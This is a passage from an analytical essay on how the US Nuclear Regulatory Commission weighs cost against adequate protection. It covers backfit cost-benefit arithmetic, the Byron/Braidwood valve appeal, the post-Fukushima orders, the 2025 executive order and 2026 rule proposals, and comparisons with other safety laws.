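Benefit = (reduction in accident frequency × population dose × dollars per person-rem × remaining years) + averted property damage

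The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person. If 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, the population dose is 100 person-rem. Averted property damage is the damage one accident would cause, multiplied by the same reduction in frequency and the same number of years.

The dollar value of a person-rem is based on the estimated chance that a person-rem will cause serious harm, mainly a fatal cancer, and on the value of a statistical life. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

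The NRC (1995) set the value at $2,000 per person-rem and limited it to health effects, which is why property damage is a separate item. It multiplied a $3 million value of life by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000, which gives $2,190, and rounded to the nearest thousand. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) announced the current value of $5,200. This figure uses 2014 dollars and a $9 million value of life, which implies a risk of about 5.8 in 10,000. The NRC's website still gave the $5,200 figure in July 2026. An analyst comparing it with today's equipment prices has to adjust it for inflation, and the 2022 revision includes a method for updating it.

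A hypothetical plant has 20 years left to run. A proposed measure would reduce the frequency of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 per year. Such an accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of 2 million person-rem and cause $10 billion of property damage.

The measure would avert an expected 20 person-rem per year (2 million divided by 100,000). At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $104,000 per year, or about $2.1 million over 20 years. For $10 billion of damage, the same reduction in frequency is worth $100,000 per year, or $2 million over the period. The total benefit is about $4.1 million, so the measure passes if it costs $3 million and fails if it costs $10 million.

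These figures leave out discounting, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive in later years. The NRC decided in 1995 that the value of a person-rem should be discounted. Discounting can change the answer. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It assumes that costs are paid at the start and benefits are counted at the end of each year.

| Assumption | Benefit | $3 million measure | $10 million measure |
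|---|---|---|---|
| As above, without discounting | $4.08 million | passes | fails |
| Discounted at 3 per cent a year | $3.04 million | just passes | fails |
| Discounted at 7 per cent a year | $2.16 million | fails | fails |
| Old value of $2,000 per person-rem, without discounting | $2.80 million | fails | fails |
| 10 years left instead of 20, without discounting | $2.04 million | fails | fails |
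| Frequency falls by 2.5 in 100,000, without discounting | $10.20 million | passes | passes |

The last row is the most troubling because a modest disagreement about how to model accidents can decide whether a $10 million measure goes ahead. Severe accidents are so rare that engineers have to estimate their frequency from models of how equipment and operators might fail, and a factor of 2.5 is not a large error for such an estimate.

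The row for a shorter operating life shows why an old plant may not have to meet a requirement that a newer one does. Conversely, a longer licence can strengthen the case for improving a plant. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow a licence renewal to last up to 40 years instead of 20, according to Power Magazine. A plant with 40 years left would gain about $8.2 million from the same measure, before discounting.

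The radiation workers receive while installing the measure can also matter. Over 20 years the measure would spare the public an expected 400 person-rem. A crew dose of 100 person-rem would offset a quarter of that benefit, and the harm to the workers would be certain, while the accident would probably never happen.

This arithmetic doesn't apply if the NRC decides that the plant needs the measure for adequate protection. The NRC would then have to require the measure even if it cost $10 million, unless a cheaper one would also provide adequate protection.

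### When a measure fails every test

The NRC normally drops a proposed backfit that fits no exception and fails the cost test. But the Commission can exempt itself from the rule, because the NRC imposed the rule on itself. It described this "administrative exemption" in 1993, and the NRC's 2020 draft records only two uses: a rule on aircraft impacts after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2012 order after the Fukushima accident. The draft allows the exemption only in "very significant circumstances" and only after the staff have failed to justify the measure in any other way.

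The exemption lets the Commission set aside the second tier's cost test. It can order an expensive improvement to a plant it does not consider unsafe, even if it cannot show that the benefit justifies the cost. It cannot, however, excuse a plant from adequate protection.

### The valves at Byron and Braidwood

A dispute over four reactors in Illinois shows how much the staff's choice of exception can matter. Exelon ran the reactors at the time, two at Byron and two at Braidwood. Each has a pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Safety valves release steam from the tank if the pressure rises too high.

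The dispute concerned what would happen if the emergency cooling pumps started by mistake while a reactor was running. They could fill the pressurizer, causing its valves to release water instead of steam. The NRC staff held that a valve not qualified for water had to be assumed to stick open. Cooling water would then keep escaping, and a fairly ordinary fault would become a small loss-of-coolant accident. That would contradict the plants' own safety reports, which stated that faults of moderate frequency would not develop into more serious ones.

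In October 2015 the NRC staff ordered Exelon to correct the problem. They admitted that the order was a backfit, because the NRC had approved the same analysis before. But they relied on the compliance exception instead of preparing a backfit analysis, arguing that the earlier approvals were based on a mistake.

Exelon appealed to the director of the NRC's reactor office, who rejected the appeal in May 2016. It then appealed to Victor McCree, the agency's executive director for operations. Both sides accepted that a minor fault must not develop into a serious one, but they disagreed about what evidence was needed to show that the valves would close again after releasing water.

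The staff said that earlier reviewers had made a mistake of fact by believing the valves were qualified for water when they were not. Exelon Generation's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) replied that those reviewers had known exactly what evidence they had, and had found it good enough. The evidence was tests and analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The staff now wanted the valves to meet an engineering code that the NRC had not invoked in the earlier reviews, and cited guidance from 2005 and 2007 that was newer than the approvals and not legally binding. Exelon argued that if this counted as a "mistake of fact", the exception would apply so widely that the rule would no longer have any effect.

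McCree appointed a review panel, which agreed with Exelon. The panel produced a 61-page report and a separate assessment of the effect on core damage frequency, which the NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) lists among the decision papers. In passages that Pietrangelo quotes, the panel placed the burden of proof on the staff and said that a new interpretation covers cases in which the staff has "changed its mind" about what a requirement means or how much assurance it needs that a plant complies. The point about assurance decided the dispute, because the staff had discovered nothing new about the valves but had decided that the old evidence was too weak.

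McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, although the reactor office disagreed with the panel. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) told its clients that McCree repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but decided the case on whether the exception applied. It advised companies that the technical question may be secondary in a backfit appeal.

That is good legal advice, but an uncomfortable result for a safety rule. The decision established that the staff could not order the change without either analysing the costs and benefits or showing that the plants needed it for adequate protection. It did not establish that the valves would close. Exelon had a fair claim to rely on approvals that the NRC had given with full knowledge of the evidence. But the plants' neighbours had no part in those approvals, and they bear the risk if the earlier reviewers were too lenient.

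The exception for redefining adequate protection would have allowed the staff to change their minds. But they would have had to defend the much stronger claim that the public lacked adequate protection without the change, and the commissioners would have had to review it.

If the hypothetical $10 million measure were a set of new valves with a benefit of $4.1 million, the staff could order it under the compliance exception but would have to drop it after a backfit analysis. If adequate protection depended on the valves, the staff would have to require them or something equally effective. Two months after McCree's decision, the Commission told the staff to consider adequate protection first. This instruction prevents them from going straight to compliance and leaving open whether the plant is safe enough to run.

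## Has cost stayed out of the floor in practice?

Formally, the NRC has mostly kept cost out of adequate protection since 1988. In its main decisions after the September 2001 attacks and the Fukushima accident, it either required a measure for adequate protection without a cost test, or classed the measure as an enhancement and openly weighed its cost.

That record does not settle the worry that UCS raised in its second lawsuit, because cost could still influence how the NRC classes a measure. The agency could set the standard low enough that an expensive measure goes beyond it, or keep the standard and find that plants already meet it. It could do either without mentioning cost. The NRC has also faced open pressure since 2025, when the President told it to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power in licensing plants.

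### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. On 12 March 2012 the NRC sent three orders to the owners of US reactors, and a fourth followed in 2013. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, a staff review of past decisions, records the legal basis for each order.

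| Order | Legal basis | Cost analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies for keeping fuel cool after an extreme natural event (2012) | Adequate protection | None |
| Reliable hardened vents (2012) | Adequate protection | None |
| Water-level instruments for spent fuel pools (2012) | Administrative exemption | None |
| Vents that still work after the core has melted (2013) | Cost-justified enhancement | Quantified benefits fell short of costs |

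The order on cooling strategies required plants to cope with losing all alternating current and their normal supply of cooling water at the same time. Operators would first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment brought from elsewhere. In 1988 the NRC had treated station blackout as a second-tier problem and required plants to withstand one for only a set number of hours. In the new order, it decided that adequate protection required them to keep going indefinitely. The NRC therefore raised the floor without comparing costs and benefits, as the D.C. Circuit had said it should.

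This is good evidence that the NRC can follow the rule, but little evidence of how the commissioners would have acted if the equipment had cost ten times as much. The staff prepared no regulatory analysis for any of the three 2012 orders, so those decisions had no official cost estimate. When the NRC leaves cost out of a decision, outsiders also lose figures they could use to look for a pattern.

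The agency sometimes estimates the cost of a first-tier requirement. It classed part of a 2008 rule on protecting sensitive security information as adequate protection, and its staff estimated that the rule would cost $15.8 million to $18.8 million. Such estimates do not prove that anyone relied on them.

The pool instruments are a stranger case. During the Fukushima accident, responders could not tell whether a spent fuel pool had lost its water. The NRC later ordered better gauges under the administrative exemption, which lets the Commission set aside its own backfit rule, and the staff review lists only qualitative reasons. The agency thus required gauges that it did not call necessary and had not shown to be worth the money. It may have thought that a gauge could not be essential to adequate protection because it does not cool the fuel. It may also have wanted to avoid declaring that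 every plant had lacked something essential.

### Filtered vents

The vent orders applied to boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment, Mark I and Mark II. These containments are small, so operators may have to release steam to keep the pressure from damaging them. If the core has melted, the steam carries radioactive material, and a filter on the vent would trap much of it.

In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended an order requiring filtered vents at these reactors. They estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor, compared with about $2 million for an unfiltered vent strong enough to work after a meltdown. The benefits they could express in dollars did not cover the cost of the filters, but the staff argued that other benefits made up the difference, above all defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

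A rough calculation shows why filters have trouble passing a cost test. Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run and a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an accident in which the filter would matter. The chance of ever needing the filter is then about 1 in 2,500. Without discounting, a $15 million filter is worth its cost only if it would prevent at least $37.5 billion of harm in that accident. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the threshold falls to $7.5 billion. The result of the cost test therefore depends heavily on the accident frequency, which nobody can measure directly.

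In March 2013 a majority of the commissioners declined to order filters and chose the stronger unfiltered vents instead. They told the staff to study a possible rule on other ways to hold back radioactive material, such as adding water to the containment. The industry preferred this approach, which would let each owner choose a method suited to its plant. The commissioners also asked for guidance on using benefits that the staff could not quantify, which suggests they were uneasy about how much the recommendation depended on such benefits. In August 2015 they ended work on a further rule without requiring filters.

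The quantified costs of the stronger vents also exceeded their quantified benefits. The NRC staff review shows a net loss of $50 million to $77 million for Mark I reactors and $45 million to $100 million for Mark II reactors, depending on the discount rate. The agency justified the order with defence in depth and other qualitative benefits, including better control of hydrogen. Qualitative arguments were enough for the cheaper vents but not for the filters. Cost very probably affected the outcome, which the law allows for an enhancement.

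It is harder to say whether filters belonged in the second tier. The staff had already treated them as an enhancement when recommending them, so the commissioners did not move them to that tier in order to reject them. But the staff also knew the price, so cost could have influenced their classification. Plants in France, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland had installed filters well before 2011, so the equipment was practical. This does not show that those countries' regulators thought a plant without filters was unsafe, or that the NRC thought so and held back because of the expense.

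### The 2019 rule

In 2012 the NRC also asked owners to use modern methods to re-estimate the earthquakes and floods that could strike their sites. Some of the new estimates exceeded what the plants had been built to withstand. This raised the question of whether the new emergency pumps and generators had to survive the re-estimated floods and earthquakes or only the original ones.

In 2015 the Commission agreed that owners needed to account for the new flood estimates in their cooling strategies. The staff's draft permanent rule, sent to the commissioners in December 2016, would have required protection against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the Commission voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule, on mitigating events beyond the design basis, kept the general duty to have the strategies and equipment.

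The majority thought the NRC had not justified the stricter requirement for all plants under the backfit rule, and preferred to consider the new hazards plant by plant. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would only have to prepare for hazards calculated decades earlier, even though the NRC now had better estimates. His argument is strong because the NRC had already called the strategies necessary for adequate protection, and a generator meant to protect a plant during a flood is of little use if the flood ruins it.

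The case resembles the earlier example of a flood standard that might rise from five metres to seven. Unless the NRC found that adequate protection required the higher standard, the change had to pass the cost test. The majority could therefore keep the old standard by saying that nobody had shown the higher one to be necessary, without having to say that it was too expensive.

That reasoning may have been sincere. A recalculated hazard can be so unlikely that a plant is adequately protected without preparing for it, and the NRC could still order changes at individual sites. The vote shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof, but we cannot tell from it whether the majority would have accepted the same evidence for a cheaper requirement.

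### How strict is the cost test above the floor?

The NRC staff review shows that the agency has approved enhancements whose measured benefits fell short of their costs, so classing an expensive measure as an enhancement is not the same as rejecting it. A 2008 rule on drug testing, fatigue and fitness for duty had an estimated cost of $445 million to $694 million, and the NRC approved it as a cost-justified enhancement without putting a dollar value on the benefits. It did the same in 2011 for parts of a rule on emergency preparedness that cost $60 million to $76 million.

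Security followed a similar pattern. The NRC issued urgent orders after the 2001 attacks as a matter of adequate protection, and it justified its 2007 rule on the attackers a plant must be able to repel in the same way. A broader security rule in 2009 cost between $590 million and $857 million, and the NRC classed part of it as an enhancement.

These cases weaken the suspicion that the NRC puts expensive measures in the second tier so that it can reject them. However, the staff compiled these cases because qualitative benefits had justified decisions that the quantified costs and benefits alone might not have, so they are not a fair sample. The review also includes a proposed letter to plant owners about electrical faults caused by fire, which the Commission refused to issue. The letter had a quantified net loss of $53 million to $67 million. Because the agency has so much room for judgment,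 it can approve one measure and reject another without consistently explaining how much a safety benefit is worth.

A better test of whether cost influences the floor would compare measures that remove similar risks at very different prices. If the NRC regularly called the cheap ones necessary and the expensive ones optional, that pattern would be hard to explain on safety grounds. The few episodes here differ in too many other ways to support such a comparison.

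### Executive Order 14300

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. In it, he accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the domestic and geopolitical costs. He also argued that other energy sources carry their own risks, such as air pollution. Judge Williams had made a similar point in the 1987 case.

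Section 3 contains the instruction that matters most for adequate protection. It requires the NRC, when it licenses and regulates, to consider what more plentiful and more innovative nuclear power would do for economic and national security, in addition to safety, health and the environment. Read literally, this covers every licensing decision, including whether a plant is safe enough to run.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 182(a), the NRC cannot use economic benefits to excuse a plant from adequate protection. In *Maine Yankee*, the agency's own appeal board rejected the idea that the need for a plant makes it safer. The President cannot change the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, and section 6(b) of this order requires the NRC to apply it "consistent with applicable law". The NRC can obey both the Act and the order by considering economic benefits where it has discretion,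 such as in deciding whether to require an enhancement beyond adequate protection or which applications to review first.

Trump's order also relies on the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It quotes Congress's wording that nuclear regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and presents this as a mandate about how the NRC must license plants. Congress put those words in a provision on the agency's mission statement. The order leaves out the same provision's instruction that the NRC remain consistent with its duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. It is also hard to describe a limit as unnecessary if adequate protection requires it.

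The ADVANCE Act might still help someone who wants to reopen the 1987 interpretation. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Congress's silence about economic costs, and Congress has now addressed economic benefits. A company could argue that judges should consider this change when they interpret "adequate". The argument is weak as long as the newer law expressly preserves the older duty, but it is stronger than any the industry could have based on the 1954 Act alone.

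The deadlines in the order may have more effect than its statements of principle. The NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months, with extensions only where the applicant is at fault, and it loses fee income if it takes too long. If an important safety test were still incomplete in the seventeenth month, the NRC would have to refuse the licence, because it cannot lawfully find that the plant provides adequate protection without sufficient evidence. But officials under orders to speed up deployment may find it easier to decide that the evidence is sufficient.

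The President also has power over the people who make these decisions. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at UCS, had warned that compromising the NRC's independence would lead to a serious accident. His warning is a prediction about how people will behave under pressure, so it can't be refuted by interpreting section 182(a).

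### The proposals of 2026

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. On 1 July 2026, the agency published its two most important proposals, one on reactor licensing and one on radiation protection. The table sorts the changes relevant to the floor. Several could affect either tier, depending on how the NRC applies them.

| Change | Tier affected | Status |
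|---|---|---|
| Remove the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" | Mainly second | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Allow case-by-case variances from public dose limits | First | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Compare societal risks and benefits for reactors in populous areas | Depends on the guidance | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Let owners use the hardship test for more engineering requirements | Mainly second | Proposed, July 2026 |
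| Set frequency thresholds for the accidents a design must handle | First | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Limit design changes ordered by the NRC | Second | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants | Second | Proposed, September 2026 |
| Use safety evidence from the Energy and War departments | Evidence for the first | Final, October 2026 |

gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that the rule on evidence from other departments was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. The July proposals do not appear to have become final by early December. In August, Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the agency expected to post the final licensing rule in December.

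The final rule is milder than the President's instruction. Trump told the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed when they tested a design. According to the NRC's summary, the rule gives applicants "an additional means" of showing that a design is safe, and gHale reports that the agency will still evaluate commercial projects independently. Section 182(a) requires the NRC itself to find that a plant provides adequate protection, so it probably could not have left that judgment to another department.

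### Radiation below the limits

US radiation rules set maximum doses for workers and the public, and also require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the limit. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each receive 20 millirem a year, well below the public limit of 100, and a filter would halve this. The filter would avert 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000 at the NRC's current value of $5,200 per person-rem. The NRC would have a good argument under ALARA for requiring the filter if it cost $20,000 a year, but if it cost $2 million a year, the owner could argue that the reduction was not reasonable.

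ALARA therefore takes cost into account, as the second tier does. The NRC proposes to replace ALARA with a "graded approach" to managing doses below the limits, but said it would keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). If those limits alone provide adequate protection, the agency may drop ALARA, a further duty that was always subject to cost.

It is unclear whether the limits are enough by themselves. Fortune (2026) explained that the limits and ALARA have worked together for about 50 years. A regulator may accept a fairly high limit because it expects actual doses to be much lower. Without ALARA, doses could rise towards a limit that nobody meant as a normal level of exposure. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, wrote that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The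 NRC would then have to show that those doses are acceptable, because it could no longer rely on ALARA to prevent them.

Other parts of the proposal affect the dose limits more directly. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight, list higher public dose and effluent thresholds among the changes. The NRC would allow some workers to exceed the annual limit as long as their dose over several years stayed within a longer-term limit. It would also permit variances from the public limit with "adequate controls", although plants can already apply for a higher limit. For accidents, the agency would replace two criteria in its guidance, which correspond to 6.3 and 2.5 rem, with a single criterion of 10 rem. The new criterion is looser for the accidents the old ones cover.

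The NRC's main reasons are scientific and administrative. ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and no dose is safe. At very low doses, researchers have difficulty distinguishing any cancers caused by radiation from other cancers, and the NRC says the model may lead to excessive caution at those doses. The NRC also considers "reasonably achievable" too subjective, because inspectors can apply it inconsistently. If the science supports higher doses, allowing them does not mean relaxing safety to save money.

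However, the NRC also gives reasons unrelated to the effects of radiation. It says that a national energy emergency and global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence "demand urgent action". It expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the department cited "economic and operational burdens" among its reasons. The department's own sites generally do not need NRC licences, so section 182(a) does not constrain it as it does the NRC, which has to defend any change to the floor on safety grounds alone.

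Abandoning the linear model could also make it harder for enhancements to pass the cost test. The backfit calculation adds up small doses to many people and gives every person-rem the same value, which makes sense only if small doses do proportionate harm. In the earlier example, a measure's benefit was $4.1 million, about half from averted radiation and half from averted property damage. If the NRC decided that half of the radiation dose came in individual doses too small to count, the benefit would fall to about $3 million. A $4 million measure that would have passed before would then fail.

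### Reactors near cities

The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, keeps the agency's preference for sites with few people nearby. But it would allow a site in a more populous area if an assessment comparing "the societal risks and societal benefits" justified the choice. The present siting rule already lets the NRC consider economic factors for some sites in areas that are neither sparsely nor very densely populated. The NRC has yet to write the guidance on how to compare risks and benefits.

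Of all the proposals, this one's wording is closest to what the opponents in *Maine Yankee* wanted, though they hoped that weighing benefits would keep a plant from opening. Whether it is lawful depends on the order of the steps. Suppose each neighbour of a reactor has a one in a million chance per year of serious harm. Moving the reactor from a place with 10,000 neighbours to one with a million leaves each person's risk unchanged but multiplies the expected number of victims by 100. If the NRC first finds that every neighbour has adequate protection, it can then ask, as an additional requirement, whether cheaper power or shorter transmission lines justify the larger total risk.

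It would be different if a site failed the safety standard because too many people lived nearby, and the NRC approved it anyway because the city needed electricity. The NRC would then be accepting a shortfall in protection in exchange for an economic benefit. The published summary of the proposal does not rule this out, so the guidance will have to rule it out.

### Hardship and engineering codes

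Section 50.55a of the NRC's regulations requires plants to follow detailed engineering codes, for example on the design and inspection of pipes and pressure vessels. Paragraph (z) lets an owner ask to use an alternative if it would provide an acceptable level of quality and safety, or if following the code would cause hardship without a compensating increase in quality or safety. Paragraph (z) now covers only some of the section's requirements. The NRC proposes to extend it to all of them, so that owners would not have to apply for a formal exemption.

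Hardship can excuse an owner from a requirement only when meeting it would add too little safety to justify the burden. Suppose the code requires an inspection of a weld that workers can reach only by dismantling a radioactive pipe. The work might cost $5 million and give the crew a substantial dose, while other tests already show that the weld is sound. The owner has a good case because the inspection would add almost nothing. If the inspection mattered, a company would have no case merely because it lacked the $5 million.

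The difficulty is the word "compensating", which lets the NRC judge that an inspection adds a little safety but not enough to justify the trouble. That is a cost-benefit judgment about a requirement that already applies to the plant, and the NRC normally presumes that a plant is adequately protected if it meets the NRC's requirements. The judgment is compatible with section 182(a) only if the plant remains adequately protected without the inspection. Extending the test to more requirements means the NRC has to check this more often.

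### Which accidents count

The licensing proposal would also settle more precisely which accidents a reactor's design has to handle. In the past the NRC often treated protection against design-basis events as the same thing as adequate protection, so this could matter more to the floor than any change with "cost" or "benefit" in its name. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes how draft guidance would divide events by how often they are likely to begin:

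- Events that start at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation are design-basis events. The designer must use cautious assumptions and show that the plant's safety-grade equipment can cope.
- Events that start less often than that, but at least once in a million years, are beyond the design basis. The designer may use realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment, but must still show sufficient safety margins.
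- Rarer events are not considered credible, and the designer need not analyse them unless another regulation requires it.

The figures refer to the upper end of the uncertainty range. If engineers expect a pipe to burst once in 20,000 years but cannot rule out once in 5,000, the burst counts as a design-basis event. If better data showed that it happens no more than once in 12,000 years, the designer could apply the less demanding standard. Across 100 reactors, an event at the one-in-10,000 threshold would begin about once a century.

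A number makes the floor easier to see and criticise, which partly answers UCS's old complaint that the NRC had no objective criteria. But someone has to choose the number, and the NRC states in the licensing proposal that it considered the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power "in developing the proposed changes". That statement covers the whole package and does not show that those benefits determined the thresholds, which the advisory committee traces to operating experience, risk studies, earlier NRC guidance and international practice. Still, if the NRC let the value of additional power plants influence what counts as a design-basis event, it would have considered cost in setting the floor, which the D.C. Circuit said it could not do. A court reviewing the final rule might reasonably ask the NRC to explain which changes those benefits affected.

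The committee, a group of independent experts whose advisory role is set out in the Atomic Energy Act, generally supported the proposal. It wrote that the changes suited smaller reactors with different risks, and that the NRC would still require defence in depth and safety margins. But it doubted the draft guidance's assumption that any design meeting the NRC's traditional regulations automatically has enough layers of protection. Regulators wrote those rules with large water-cooled reactors in mind, so a reactor with a new coolant might satisfy them all and still have a weakness that regulators hadn't foreseen.

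The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also discussed a change that would let owners use risk calculations to decide whether they may alter a plant without asking the NRC first. Each alteration could raise the frequency of core damage by up to 1 in 2 million per year, as long as the plant's total stayed below 1 in 10,000 per year. The limit on the total matters because an owner could make many alterations that each add very little risk. The committee warned more generally that dropping detailed requirements could "inadvertently introduce new safety vulnerabilities", and that the revision might contain contradictions because it was so broad and so fast.

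### Changes the NRC may order

Trump told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC responded with new thresholds for plants that use a certified design or a reactor made under a manufacturing licence. In doing so, it dropped its power to order changes merely to keep plants of the same design alike, which does not affect adequate protection. The NRC also has a sensible reason to limit late changes, which are expensive and can introduce new mistakes.

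No threshold can lawfully stop the NRC from ordering a change that adequate protection requires. If inspectors find halfway through construction that a cooling system will not work, the money already spent on it is irrelevant, as it was in *Power Reactor*. A threshold could still raise the amount of proof that staff need before they may act. A similar question about proof decided the dispute over the valves at Byron and Braidwood.

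*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further proposal, from September 2026, that would update how the NRC sets "new or revised requirements for existing facilities", a description that fits the backfit rule. The NRC may rewrite the cost test, but not the duty to ensure adequate protection. The agency's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the proposal for May, four months before it came out, and the final rule for 23 November.

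### The argument over the changes

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defends the proposals as better regulation rather than a trade of safety for money. He says the agency is "not lowering the standard for safety" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026). He also says the licensing proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism" and that the old rules have not kept up with technology or the country's energy needs (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC estimates that the licensing changes would save it and the industry $1.86 billion in total, or about $800 million when discounted at 7 per cent a year.

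The industry asked for much of this. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended allowing reactors nearer to populated areas, setting clear probability thresholds for accidents and applying strict criteria to changes the NRC imposes during construction. It argued that cutting low-value work improves safety because it frees engineers and inspectors to work on larger risks. This is a serious argument because some of the backfits that Congress's auditors described in 1985 had not improved safety.

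Nieh's defence is persuasive for rules that are unnecessary, and the D.C. Circuit never required the NRC to keep a precaution that does nothing. But calling a rule unnecessary assumes a view of how much protection is adequate. Someone who thinks the existing standard was right will see a lower one as a loss of safety, while the NRC can describe the same change as removing excess caution. The savings don't show which view is right, because a regulation can be expensive whether or not it is needed.

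Independent experts are in the best position to judge such claims, and the NRC is reducing their role. In the 2025 order, Trump told the agency to cut the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. New designs should still receive outside scrutiny, but the NRC will have more say over what else the committee examines.

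## How do other safety laws treat cost at the minimum?

Few safety laws exclude cost as completely as the Atomic Energy Act does under the D.C. Circuit's reading. US air pollution law comes closest. US workplace safety law lets the regulator consider what an industry can afford. British law allows cost to be weighed only once a risk is low enough to tolerate, and lawyers have disputed whether EU medical device law allows cost to be considered at all. None of these laws lowers the standard merely because one company is short of money.

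| Law | Cost is excluded from | Cost enters | A firm that cannot comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air quality standards | The permitted level of pollution | When states divide up the cuts and authorities set deadlines | May get a variance or more time, or may have to close |
| US hazardous air pollutants (1987 ruling) | The decision on what is safe | In the extra margin below the safe level | May have to close |
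| US limits on toxic substances at work | Any weighing of workers' health against money | When the regulator asks what the industry can achieve | May have to close, but can escape a penalty if it did all it feasibly could |
| British safety law | Risks above the limit of tolerability | Below that limit, if a precaution costs grossly more than it is worth | Must stop the activity |
| EU medical devices | The duty to reduce risk, on the strict reading | Perhaps through the "state of the art", and in deadlines | Cannot sell the device |

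### Air quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. The limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", which is close to the wording of section 182(a). After the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits.

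The companies argued that a very strict limit could damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing their workers and customers. Judge Williams had made much the same point about nuclear safety. Justice Scalia, who wrote for the Court, called the companies' argument "unquestionably true" but said Congress had foreseen the problem and dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. The 1970 version, for example, let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose continued operation was essential to public health.

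States can consider cost when they decide how to meet the limits. Suppose a city has to cut emissions by 1,000 tons a year, and one factory can do this for $500 a ton and another for $5,000. The state can ask the first factory to make the whole cut, which saves $4.5 million a year without making the city's air any dirtier. A company in difficulty can also ask its state for a variance. A nuclear regulator cannot shift the burden from one plant to another, because a safer reactor somewhere else does not protect people who live near a dangerous one.

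Cost also affects the timetable. Justice Breyer noted in a separate opinion that the EPA could give an area up to ten years to meet a standard, depending partly on whether controls were feasible, and that in 1981 Congress allowed steelmakers up to three more years. During these extensions people breathe air that fails the standard, so the limit protects them less than its wording suggests. A plant that gets neither a variance nor more time faces the choice a Senate committee described in 1970, when it wrote that existing sources "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

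*Whitman* supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling on nuclear plants, because the justices refused to read words as modest as "adequate margin" as giving a regulator power to consider cost. But the Clean Air Act expressly mentions cost in many other provisions, so its omission from this one is evidence that Congress meant to exclude it. The D.C. Circuit had to contrast the Atomic Energy Act with other statutes, such as the Flood Control Act. Justice Breyer would ordinarily read silence as allowing a regulator to consider a rule's serious harmful effects. He agreed with the result in *Whitman* only because the Clean Air Act's history showed that Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology. On his approach, the nuclear case would depend heavily on the hearings of the 1970s, which are much less clear.

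The companies also suspected the EPA of secretly considering cost. Scalia answered that proof would justify striking down the standard, but not changing the law. UCS suspected the NRC of the same thing.

### A safe level and a margin

A different section of the Clean Air Act covers especially hazardous pollutants, for which the EPA had to provide "an ample margin of safety". One is vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It causes cancer, and scientists could not identify a risk-free level of exposure.

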